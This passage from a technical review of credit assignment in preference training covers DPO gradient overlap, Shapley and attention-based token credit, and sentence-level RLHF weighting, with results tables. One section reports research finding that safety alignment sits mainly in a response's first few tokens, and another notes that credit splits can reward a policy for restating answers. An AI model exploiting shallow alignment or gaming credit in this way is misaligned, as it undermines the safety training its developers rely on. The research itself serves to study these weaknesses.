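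Ren demonstrates the idea on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect for an image of a 0. These side effects accumulated over training and then faded as the network neared its final state.

Language models show similar effects. Ren fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred responses from each of two preference datasets, and tracked the probabilities of other responses to 500 of the prompts. The training was supervised fine-tuning, which gives every token in the preferred response a coefficient of 1 and uses no rejected response. Paraphrases of the training response first became more probable, because they resemble it, and later less probable, because they compete with it for probability. Scrambled versions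 became steadily less probable. The preferred response to one training question also became steadily more probable as an answer to a different question, where it made no sense. Ren suggests this may be why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations, in which a model uses a phrase or fact from one context in another.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to reduce refusals of harmless requests, applies the same calculation to the first token of a response to estimate how training on one prompt affects another.

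Ren assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this influence can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and confirms such shifts in a toy model. An overlap measured at one moment may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will generalize from a long training run.

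Shared parameters also link the two responses in a preference pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. One small DPO step changes those log probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

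where $C$ is positive. Suppose the squared sizes are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one, and the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5. Then the preferred response falls by $C$ and the rejected one by $4C$. The preferred response's lead grows, as DPO intends, but both responses become less likely. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which produces this pattern. It is one explanation for the falling implicit rewards of preferred responses mentioned in the previous section.

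The overlap grows with the number of similar tokens in the two responses. In the simplified settings that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the overlap can be large for whole responses even when it is small or negative between individual tokens. They therefore suggest applying the loss to only some of the tokens. This is a reason to expect finer credit to change the outcome even when the judgment stays the same.

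### A hundred pushes against one

As an illustration, suppose a dataset has 100 prompts. Each preferred answer opens with "Happy to help!" and contains one fact specific to its prompt, and the rejected answers have neither. Suppose also that the opening depends on the same parameters for every prompt, while each fact depends on its own parameters. At the start, the model produces the opening and each fact with probability 0.5. Each update widens the gap between the logits of the right and wrong choices by 0.1 times one minus the current probability of the right choice.

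After one pass through the data, the opening "Happy to help!" has been reinforced 100 times, and its probability has risen from 50% to about 90%. Each of the 100 facts has been reinforced only once and has risen from 50% to about 51%, even though every token got the same credit each time it appeared. On a new prompt, the model will probably use that opening, and the 100 facts won't help it.

The result depends on how the phrase is distributed between the preferred and rejected answers. If it opens 60 preferred answers and 40 rejected ones, and no pair shares it, the opening gets a net 20 pushes, still far more than one. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore become a strong habit. If both answers in a pair open with the phrase, the pushes cancel exactly in DPO, because the same tokens in the same context get equal and opposite coefficients.

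DPO can also make the facts harder to learn once the model has learned the phrase, because its coefficient shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected response's. If the opening phrase alone provides a lead of 2 in implicit reward, the coefficient falls from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.12\beta$ for every token in the pair, including the tokens that state the facts.

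However, preferred answers can share substance too. Answer A about the jacket ends by checking its result. A check on another prompt would use different words and numbers, but some of the same parameters might control whether the model checks at all. If all 100 preferred answers check their results, this habit could also get close to 100 pushes. By this calculation, training favours whatever the preferred answers share and the rejected ones lack, whether style or substance.

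Style still has one advantage. An identical phrase straight after the prompt involves the same tokens in similar contexts, so its updates are likely to overlap. Updates for checking overlap only if the model already represents checking as one general activity. A model without such a representation would learn 100 separate checks, each from a single update. Individual facts are hard to learn for the same reason. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly, and that it takes up a lot of their capacity. How the training signal divides between style tokens and task tokens has to be measured, and the section on style and substance covers that question.

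### What the first half of a response can teach

If much of the learning happens on the openings of responses, training on openings alone should work fairly well. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by keeping only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in both responses of each pair, which in effect gives the rest no credit. They trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on three datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Because language models had written the responses in those datasets, the researchers repeated the test on SHP, which has human-written responses and human preferences.

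| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

With half the tokens, the reward models' overall scores stayed within a point of the full-data scores on three datasets and rose by six points on RLHFlow. The human-written data make it unlikely that this pattern comes only from how language models generate text. But scores in individual categories changed a lot, in both directions. On Skywork, keeping 40% of the tokens raised the reasoning score from 70.4 to 81.0 and lowered the chat score from 80.7 to 70.4. On RLHFlow, keeping half the tokens raised the reasoning score from 59.8 to 83.7, while the other categories barely moved.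 Cutting the responses therefore changed what the reward models learned, even where the overall score changed little.

DPO gave a similar result. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.5% before training to 24.9% after training on full responses. It was 25.2% after training on half of each response, 24.9% with 40%, and 21.1% with a quarter, which was no better than before training.

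In another test, the DPO model wrote the start of each response and the reference model wrote the rest. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, these responses scored higher on a reward model than responses produced by blending the two models' predictions throughout. Much of DPO's effect on a response was therefore in place once the opening was written.

These results do not imply that judges care only about openings. A response that starts well usually continues well, so the first half helps predict the quality of the second. Half of an average Arena response is also about 400 tokens, far more than a greeting. Because the cuts kept a percentage of each response's tokens, the longer response in a pair would generally stay longer, so the reward models could still have used length. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve scores while moving models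 further from what people value.

### Why learning concentrates in the opening tokens

Safety training provides an extreme example of responses that share an opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined how two chat models responded to 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The KL divergence between each chat model and its base model, which had no safety training, was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

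The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole response itself, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how a response starts.

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute this uneven learning to the responses used in training. People who write example refusals don't begin by complying and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom writes other kinds of responses to learn from. On this explanation, training does little to change how the model predicts later tokens in those other responses because it rarely includes them.

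Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive the concentration from the gradients instead, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some position in every training response, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, and that the logits change at a rate of at most $C$ as the parameters change. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those later positions is then less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. This extends the earlier point about "help" after "Happy to" to the rest of a refusal.

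The result extends from one update to a whole training run if the second derivatives and the loss gradient are also bounded and the step size is small enough. Under these conditions, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave its later predictions close to the base model's.

Their own measurements support only a weaker version of the main assumption. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response, two Llama base models became much more confident after the first few tokens, but the later tokens still had average probabilities of around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, which does not imply any concentration. The push on a token's own logit is just over half as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.05. The argument could still hold for many individual tokens, since an average of 0.5 can come from a mix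 of nearly certain and very unlikely tokens.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute unequal learning to token position itself. They argue that early tokens get a stronger signal because they affect all later predictions, and that the signal weakens as the model depends on a longer context. As evidence, they count tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of the common ones are punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens, which they interpret as a sign of incomplete training.

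That interpretation is doubtful. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever the two models' predictions differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, even if safety training worked as intended. The counts also fall at later positions, as expected if the two models simply agree more there.

The confidence and position explanations make different predictions about a late token on which the model is undecided, such as "0.8" in the middle of the jacket answer. That token should get a large push if confidence matters, but a smaller push than an equally uncertain token at the start if position matters. The formula for the logits contains no term for position, which favours the confidence explanation, although the effect of the parameters on the logits may itself vary with position. Refusals cannot easily separate the two explanations, because nearly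 all their uncertain tokens come at the start.

### What a reward strengthens

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues more generally that reward is better understood as a signal that changes an agent than as the goal the agent comes to pursue, which is how researchers often describe it. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever in the robot's network recognizes trash and picks it up. The robot need not come to care about reward, since thoughts about reward played no part in what it did.

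Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, in response to the common argument that selecting for agents that get high reward should produce agents that want it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The jacket pair has the same ambiguity. On Turner's view, what the model learns depends on how it produced the answer as well as on why the judge preferred it.

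The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner added a note that this is not true in general for policy gradients, and changed the wording to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. For example, suppose a logit equals $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$, where $h_1$ is active when the model has worked out the discount and $h_2$ is active when the prompt mentions money. Both features equal 1, while $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so only $h_1$ helped to produce the token. But the gradient of the logit with respect to each weight equals the activity of its feature, so rewarding the token increases both weights equally. The token is then more likely on a later prompt that mentions money but has no discount, because $w_2$ is now positive.

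More precise credit on tokens would not prevent this. Even if all the credit went to "0.8", training could strengthen the method for reversing a discount, a memory of similar problems, or an association with the word "jacket". Dividing credit differently changes which predictions training reinforces, but how those predictions become more likely depends on the network's existing features and weights. Turner makes much the same point in a footnote to his essay, writing that the claim that reward strengthens existing thoughts is really about how updates depend on current weights. The footnote refers to the neural tangent kernel, the same measure of overlap that Ren uses.

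Turner later restricted the essay's argument to model-free policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO. The essay also leaves open how the argument applies to preference training, where the language model already has many habits from pretraining.

### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random, regardless of its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. These experiments, and the follow-up work described here, used mathematics problems with automatic rewards, not human preferences.

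In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average, because the advantage is unrelated to the response and so the update averages zero for every token. One proposed explanation for why they do have an effect is the cap on updates in PPO and GRPO, described in the previous section. Suppose the cap stops updates to a token once its probability has changed by 20%. A token at 0.99 can never rise by 20%, so the cap limits only its decreases, whereas a token at 0.02 can reach the limit in both directions. Random updates could then favour tokens that were already likely and amplify a habit from pretraining. Shao and colleagues identified that habit as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help this model with mathematics.

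Later work suggests the finding is much less general. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The gains may also have arisen because the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from the cap is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model explains the gains, which they also found outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models.

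*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that capped updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated a model's predictions are, without teaching it which answers are right. It also notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format, so a low starting score may explain part of an apparent gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a math problem. In another test, two starting versions of the model changed by different amounts even though they trained on identical responses and rewards.

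The same rewards had different effects on different models, which supports the part of Turner's argument about existing weights. The results do not support the simpler idea that reward strengthens whatever came before it, because random rewards follow good and bad computations equally often and so should produce no consistent improvement. If the gains were real, they came from the algorithm's bias or from chance, acting on tendencies the model already had. If they came from memorized problems, they are weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

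If a new way of dividing credit improves a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark, the improvement may have little to do with how the credit was divided. A stronger test would compare the method with randomly assigned credit, include a second family of models, and use problems written after the models were trained.

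## Ways of dividing one score among tokens and sentences

Suppose a reward model gives answer A about the jacket a score of 2. Several methods can divide this score among the answer's tokens without collecting more judgments. They base the split on the reward model's internals, a model already trained on preferences, or the boundaries between sentences. As explained earlier, a split can bias the updates if a token's credit depends on later text.

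### Three splits from a reward model

RED, the earlier example from Li and colleagues, credits each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

The credit RED gives each token depends only on the text so far. Calculating it takes little extra computation because the reward model already has an internal state for every token, and RED only applies the final scoring layer to each one. But developers train reward models on finished responses, so a score for half a sentence may mean little.

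Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights instead. A transformer combines information from many tokens before it produces a score, and the attention weights are the proportions in which it combines them. Let $\alpha_t$ be the weight on token $t$ in the last layer, rescaled so that the weights over the response add up to 1. In attention-based credit (ABC), each token gets

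$$\tilde r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x,y)$$

Here no token's credit can be computed until the response ends, because both the weights and the score come from the finished text. Chan and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same, because the credit assigned so far can serve as a potential. But the text so far determines that potential only if the rest of the response is already certain, as when a model always picks its most likely token. In RLHF the model samples its tokens, so the same text can lead to different endings. They note that one could average over all possible endings, but the credit from a single sampled response is not such an average.

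Attention weights are also never negative, so every token gets credit with the same sign as the whole response. A rude remark in an answer with a positive score would get positive credit.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, allow negative credit by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are $N$ parts of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The rule adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when part $i$ arrives:

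$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all parts, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the parts in $S$ are present and blank spaces replace the others. Twenty parts have about a million subsets, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation that treats groups of parts as blocks. The calculation can only be done once the response is finished. They prove that the best policy stays the same because the total reward does, but this does not guarantee that the updates lead to that policy.

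The paper compares Shapley values with ABC on a film review that continues the prompt "While some scenes were". The review first calls the scenes disturbing and ends with "powerful and moving story". ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the earlier words. The Shapley values are 4.0 for "moving", 2.2 for "powerful", and negative for parts of the remark about disturbing scenes.

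### The jacket answer under three splits

An invented reward model lets us compare the splits on answer A. It gives 0.2 for a greeting, 1.2 if the figure of £100 appears anywhere, and 0.6 if the response both explains the set-up and does the division. The prompt alone scores 0. Answer A has four parts: the greeting, the sentence explaining that £80 is 80% of the price, the division, and the check. Both the division and the check contain the figure 100. For ABC, suppose the attention weights on the four parts are 5%, 15%, 20% and 60%, leaning toward the end as in the film review.

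| Part of answer A | Change in score (RED) | Attention weights (ABC) | Shapley values (SCAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Explanation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Division | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Check | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

RED gives 90% of the score to the division, and ABC gives 60% to the check. The explanation gets nothing from RED because it earns no points until the division follows. A good PPO value model, which forecasts the final score, would credit the explanation as soon as the policy wrote it. The Shapley values equally split the 1.2 points for the right figure between the two parts that contain it, and the 0.6 points between the two parts that earn them together.

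These differences can change what the model learns. The invented reward model would give answer A a score of 2 with or without the check. Suppose the policy has just written the division and can either stop or go on to check. Under RED, neither choice brings any further reward. Under the Shapley split, checking brings 0.6 and stopping brings nothing. Adding the check lowers the division's credit from 1.5 to 0.9, but the policy has already written the division, so that loss cannot discourage the check. Training therefore pushes the policy toward checking, although the check doesn't raise the answer's score. Any sentence that repeated the figure would earn the same credit, so the policy could equally learn to restate its answers.

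### How much depends on getting the split right

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary PPO and with a split that gives every token an equal share of the score, and so contains no information about which words mattered. They used GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to write summaries, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA for dialogue.

| Average reward during training | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | ABC |
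|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal shares produced about six-sevenths of ABC's gain. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary PPO often failed partway through training, but all the methods that spread the reward, including equal shares, stayed stable. ABC also lowered the error of PPO's value model in the dialogue task. These results fit the earlier prediction that a split helps most where the value model is inaccurate. They also mean that a higher reward is weak evidence that a method found the right words.

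Li and colleagues tested this more directly by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. On question answering, training with noise as large as the natural variation among a response's token rewards still beat ordinary PPO. In theory, such noise does not change the average update, because the noise does not depend on what the model writes next.

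Cao and colleagues compared Shapley values for phrases and for tokens on summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both led to about the same reward, but a thousand training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases and 48 with tokens. They ran each version only once because of the compute required, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the results show no sign that using tokens instead of phrases helped.

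The rankings of the methods also change from paper to paper. Cao and colleagues ran the dialogue task with Chan and colleagues' code, and equal shares ended below ordinary PPO, at 6.17 against 6.93. The earlier figures are averages over training, while these are test scores after training, so equal shares may speed up learning without improving the result. ABC, the attention-based split, beat ordinary PPO in all three of its original tasks but fell below it when Li and colleagues tested question answering. With the first LLaMA model, ABC's reward was −0.43, against 1.46 for PPO.

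RED scored 3.48 in the same test. GPT-4 also judged it an improvement, preferring the RED model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. With Llama 3, though, RED raised the reward from 3.97 to 5.63 but hardly changed GPT-4's overall preference, because wins rose from 38% to 44.5% and losses rose from 25.5% to 31.5%. The reward model and GPT-4 evidently used different criteria, so raising the reward faster need not produce answers that GPT-4 prefers.

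### Log-ratios from a preference-trained model

After DPO training, a model's log-ratios differ from token to token, as in the job-offer summary with planted errors. Reinforced token optimization (RTO), a method from Zhong and colleagues, first trains a model $\pi_D$ with DPO and then uses its log-ratios as token rewards in PPO:

$$\tilde r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

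Once the DPO model is frozen, each reward depends only on the text so far. But the rewards add up to the DPO model's implicit reward for the response, which is a different total from the score of a separate reward model. Used alone, they also lead nowhere new. If PPO maximizes them with the same $\beta$ on its KL penalty, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

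and the best policy is the DPO model itself. To get beyond that model, training needs a second source of reward or a different penalty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, add that RTO inherits the limitations of DPO's model of preferences and makes the training pipeline more complex.

Log-ratios can also become uninformative when developers train only a small part of the model. Many academic experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, argues that LoRA keeps the policy so close to the reference model that the log-ratios become tiny, and that converting them to weights then distorts them. Suppose two tokens have log-ratios of 0.001 and 0.003. If the method adds 0.1 to each for numerical safety, their weights are 49.5% and 50.5%, which is almost uniform credit. Without the constant, the weights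 are 25% and 75%, so a tiny difference produces a large contrast. The paper's experiments used mathematics problems with an answer checker, not preferences. If the argument also holds for preference training, a LoRA experiment that finds no benefit from log-ratio credit may be weak evidence about training the full model.

### Credit that shifts during training

A frozen DPO model gives a fixed estimate of which tokens matter, but such estimates change while DPO is still running. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward and found that only 56% of the top tokens were the same early and late in training.

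Their method lets the credit change along with the model. It multiplies each token's implicit reward $\hat r_t$ by a credit $c_t$ inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} c_t\,\hat r_t - \sum_{t \in B} c_t\,\hat r_t\Big)$$

A small network sets $c_t$ from the size of $\hat r_t$ and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. It uses these inputs because, if each implicit reward is a true signal plus independent noise, the total has the least noise for a given amount of signal when each credit is proportional to the signal's size divided by the noise variance. Uncertainty serves as a proxy for the noise because log-ratios varied more during training where the reference model was unsure.

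The two inputs depend only on the text up to and including the token. The method then rescales the credits to average 1 over the response, which requires the finished text. This matters less in DPO than in PPO, because DPO learns from stored responses.

The learned credits shifted even more than the implicit rewards. In a separate run with LoRA, the top fifth of tokens by credit early in training shared 33.6% of its members with the final top fifth. Two unrelated rankings would share 20%, so the early credits were a poor guide to the final ones. Zhao and colleagues also tried freezing the credits after a short warm-up. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model called ArmoRM choosing the preferred responses, the results were:

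| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score | MT-Bench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 | 46.3% |
| Frozen credit | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 | 45.6% |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 | 40.0% |

The frozen credits came from a model that had barely begun to learn preferences, so the comparison doesn't show that credits from a finished DPO model, as in RTO, would do as badly.

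Updating the credits helped considerably on the first two benchmarks but hurt on the third, MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that average absolute ratings need not track pairwise wins, but the MT-Bench win rate also fell in this setting. When a different model chose the preferred responses, the MT-Bench score still fell, from 8.0 to 7.4, while the win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. The smaller Llama model, trained with LoRA, improved on both. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause of the drop open, but because MT-Bench conversations include a follow-up question, it could mean that the 8-billion-parameter model's gains carried over poorly to another format.

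The method is also circular, because the credit network trains on the same loss as the policy and can reduce it by emphasizing tokens that already separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. If the model learns a stock greeting first, the greeting's implicit reward will be large, and the network may give it even more credit.

### From tokens to segments and sentences

Other methods use units larger than a token. In a 2025 method from Yin and colleagues, a new segment begins wherever the next token is hard to predict. The reward model scores each segment given the text before it, and training fits the average of the $K$ segment scores to preferences between whole responses:

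$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Each $r_k$ depends only on the text up to the end of segment $k$. As with token rewards, votes on whole responses aren't enough to determine the right segment scores.

MA-RLHF, from Chai and colleagues, groups neighbouring tokens into macro actions and treats each group as one decision, so credit passes back through fewer steps. With groups of five tokens, a rise in predicted reward 60 tokens later is 12 decisions away, and under the earlier discount it counts for about 54% of its size instead of 5%.

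Chen and colleagues argue that sentences are the natural unit, because people judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and single tokens often can't be judged that way. Their method, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

To find each sentence's share of the score, the method deletes one word at a time from the sentence, up to three times, and scores the altered response. Each deletion changes both the score and the sentence's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then finds a vector $v_i$ for each sentence that describes how changes in its meaning affect the score. The estimate must be rough, because at most three deletions are used to fit such a long vector.

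The vectors go into a matrix with entries $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$. Next, the method looks for positive numbers $b_i$ such that $b_i\,(Mb)_i = 1$ for every sentence, a condition borrowed from the theory of bargaining. With $u = Mb$, sentence $i$ gets the share

$$\omega_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

If the sentences' vectors are at right angles, each $u_i$ is the length of $v_i$. A sentence whose edits change the score twice as much then gets twice the share. The length doesn't show whether the sentence helps or hurts, so a harmful sentence in a well-scored response can get a large positive share.

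Within a sentence, a small network gives each token $t$ a positive number, and the token's share $c_t$ is that number divided by the sentence's total. The token's weight is $w_t = \omega_i c_t$. PPO then uses the advantage

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $\bar w$ is the average weight, and $\lambda$ sets how far the credit can depart from uniform. The clip function keeps extreme weights within bounds. S2T-RLHF therefore needs the finished response, and it multiplies a shared advantage by weights without crediting tokens for later rewards. The neutrality results don't cover it.

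Equal sentence shares also give more weight to each token in a short sentence, if each share is split equally among the sentence's tokens. Suppose the greeting in answer A, "Happy to help!", has 4 tokens and the explanation has 20. Each token in the greeting then has five times the weight of a token in the explanation, before clipping. Equal shares could thus strengthen stock phrases, which tend to be short. Chen and colleagues tried shares proportional to sentence length, which would remove this effect, but those did slightly worse than equal shares in comparisons with ordinary PPO.

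### Four granularities compared

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B with LoRA and PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A smaller Gemma model served as the reward model. Chen and colleagues compared four variants:

- The sequence variant is ordinary PPO with one score for the whole response.
- The sentence-only variant uses the bargaining shares and divides each one equally among the sentence's tokens.
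- The token-only variant gives every sentence the same share and weights the tokens within it.
- The combined variant uses both steps.

Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and RM-Gemma-7B (a larger reward model), then compared the combined variant's answers with those of the other variants and two earlier methods. The table shows the combined variant's wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Combined variant against | GPT-4o-mini: wins / losses | RM-Gemma-7B: wins / losses |
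|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Sentence-only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token-only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% / 38.0% | 48.7% / 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% / 43.1% | 45.8% / 44.1% |

The combined variant won more often than it lost in every row, though its lead over SCAR was under two points with the second judge. It also beat ordinary PPO with two smaller policies, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The order of the other variants is less clear. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the combined variant led sentence-only by more than it led token-only, so this result doesn't favor sentences alone over tokens alone. Each training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO, mostly because of the extra scoring after deletions.

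Further tests compared three of the variants directly with ordinary PPO. The results show a problem with the whole comparison when read alongside the average KL divergence from the starting model late in training.

| Variant | Wins / losses against sequence | Average KL, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | – | 0.0052 |
| Sentence-only | 48.5% / 39.1% | 0.0062 |
| Token-only | 51.4% / 38.8% | 0.0090 |
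| Combined | 53.3% / 38.3% | 0.0084 |

The two variants that did best also moved furthest from the starting model, about 60% to 70% further than ordinary PPO. In the run that Chen and colleagues plot, the four variants rank in the same order by final reward as by final KL divergence, with the combined variant first. The variants therefore differ both in granularity and in how much training changed the model. Ordinary PPO might have won as often if it had run for longer or with a weaker KL penalty.

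Weights can change the strength of training even when they average 1. In the earlier example, the push on the logit of "0.8" was 0.7 and the push on "help" was 0.01, a total of 0.71. If the weights are 2 for "0.8" and 0 for "help", the average is still 1, but the total push is 1.4. A method that favours uncertain tokens therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate.

To separate the two effects, researchers can compare models at the same KL divergence. Chan and colleagues did this for film reviews and found that ABC had a higher reward than ordinary PPO at almost every KL value. Cao and colleagues also report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence for Shapley values on film reviews. So redistributing credit can do more than make the model change faster, at least with GPT-2 and a positive-sentiment classifier. The four-way comparison of granularities did not control for KL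 divergence.

### Instability at high learning rates

Chen and colleagues put more weight on stability than on win rates. They tried learning rates of 0.000005, 0.000008 and 0.00001, up from 0.000003 in the main experiment, and followed the first 500 updates. At each rate, the token-only variant moved away from the starting model faster than the others, and its reward and entropy (the spread of its predictions) fluctuated more. The gap widened as the learning rate rose. The sentence-only variant stayed about as close to the starting model as ordinary PPO, and the combined variant drifted much less than the token-only one.

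At the highest rate, the rewards in an example run with ABC and one with SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, even as the models kept moving away from their starting point. The combined variant's reward stayed comparatively steady. The researchers' explanation is that a reward model's score is a noisy estimate, and concentrating it on a few tokens amplifies the noise.

The collapses don't show the effect of granularity alone, because S2T-RLHF also mixes in uniform credit and clips extreme weights. The token-only variant is a fairer comparison because it has the same limits on its weights, and it was still less stable than the sentence-only variant. Part of its instability could come from the stronger pushes described above, in which case a lower learning rate would help. At the normal learning rate, the evidence is weaker. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective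 changed by an average of 0.001 between checkpoints for the combined variant and 0.011 for ordinary PPO, but the reported spreads of 0.013 and 0.034 are larger than those averages.

### Tests beyond the training prompts

These experiments mostly measure reward, stability and win rates, none of which identifies a disposition.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing outside the training distribution. Without further training, they tested the models trained on HH-RLHF on prompts from four other datasets, two about toxic language and two about safety. RM-Gemma-7B judged the answers. The table gives the combined variant's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

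| Prompts | Against ordinary PPO | Against ABC | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (training data) | +11.6 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | +3.0 | −2.0 | +7.2 |
| AdvBench | +9.1 | +11.1 | −5.2 |
| ToxiGen | +3.2 | −4.0 | +0.2 |
| SafeRLHF | +8.2 | +0.6 | +4.2 |

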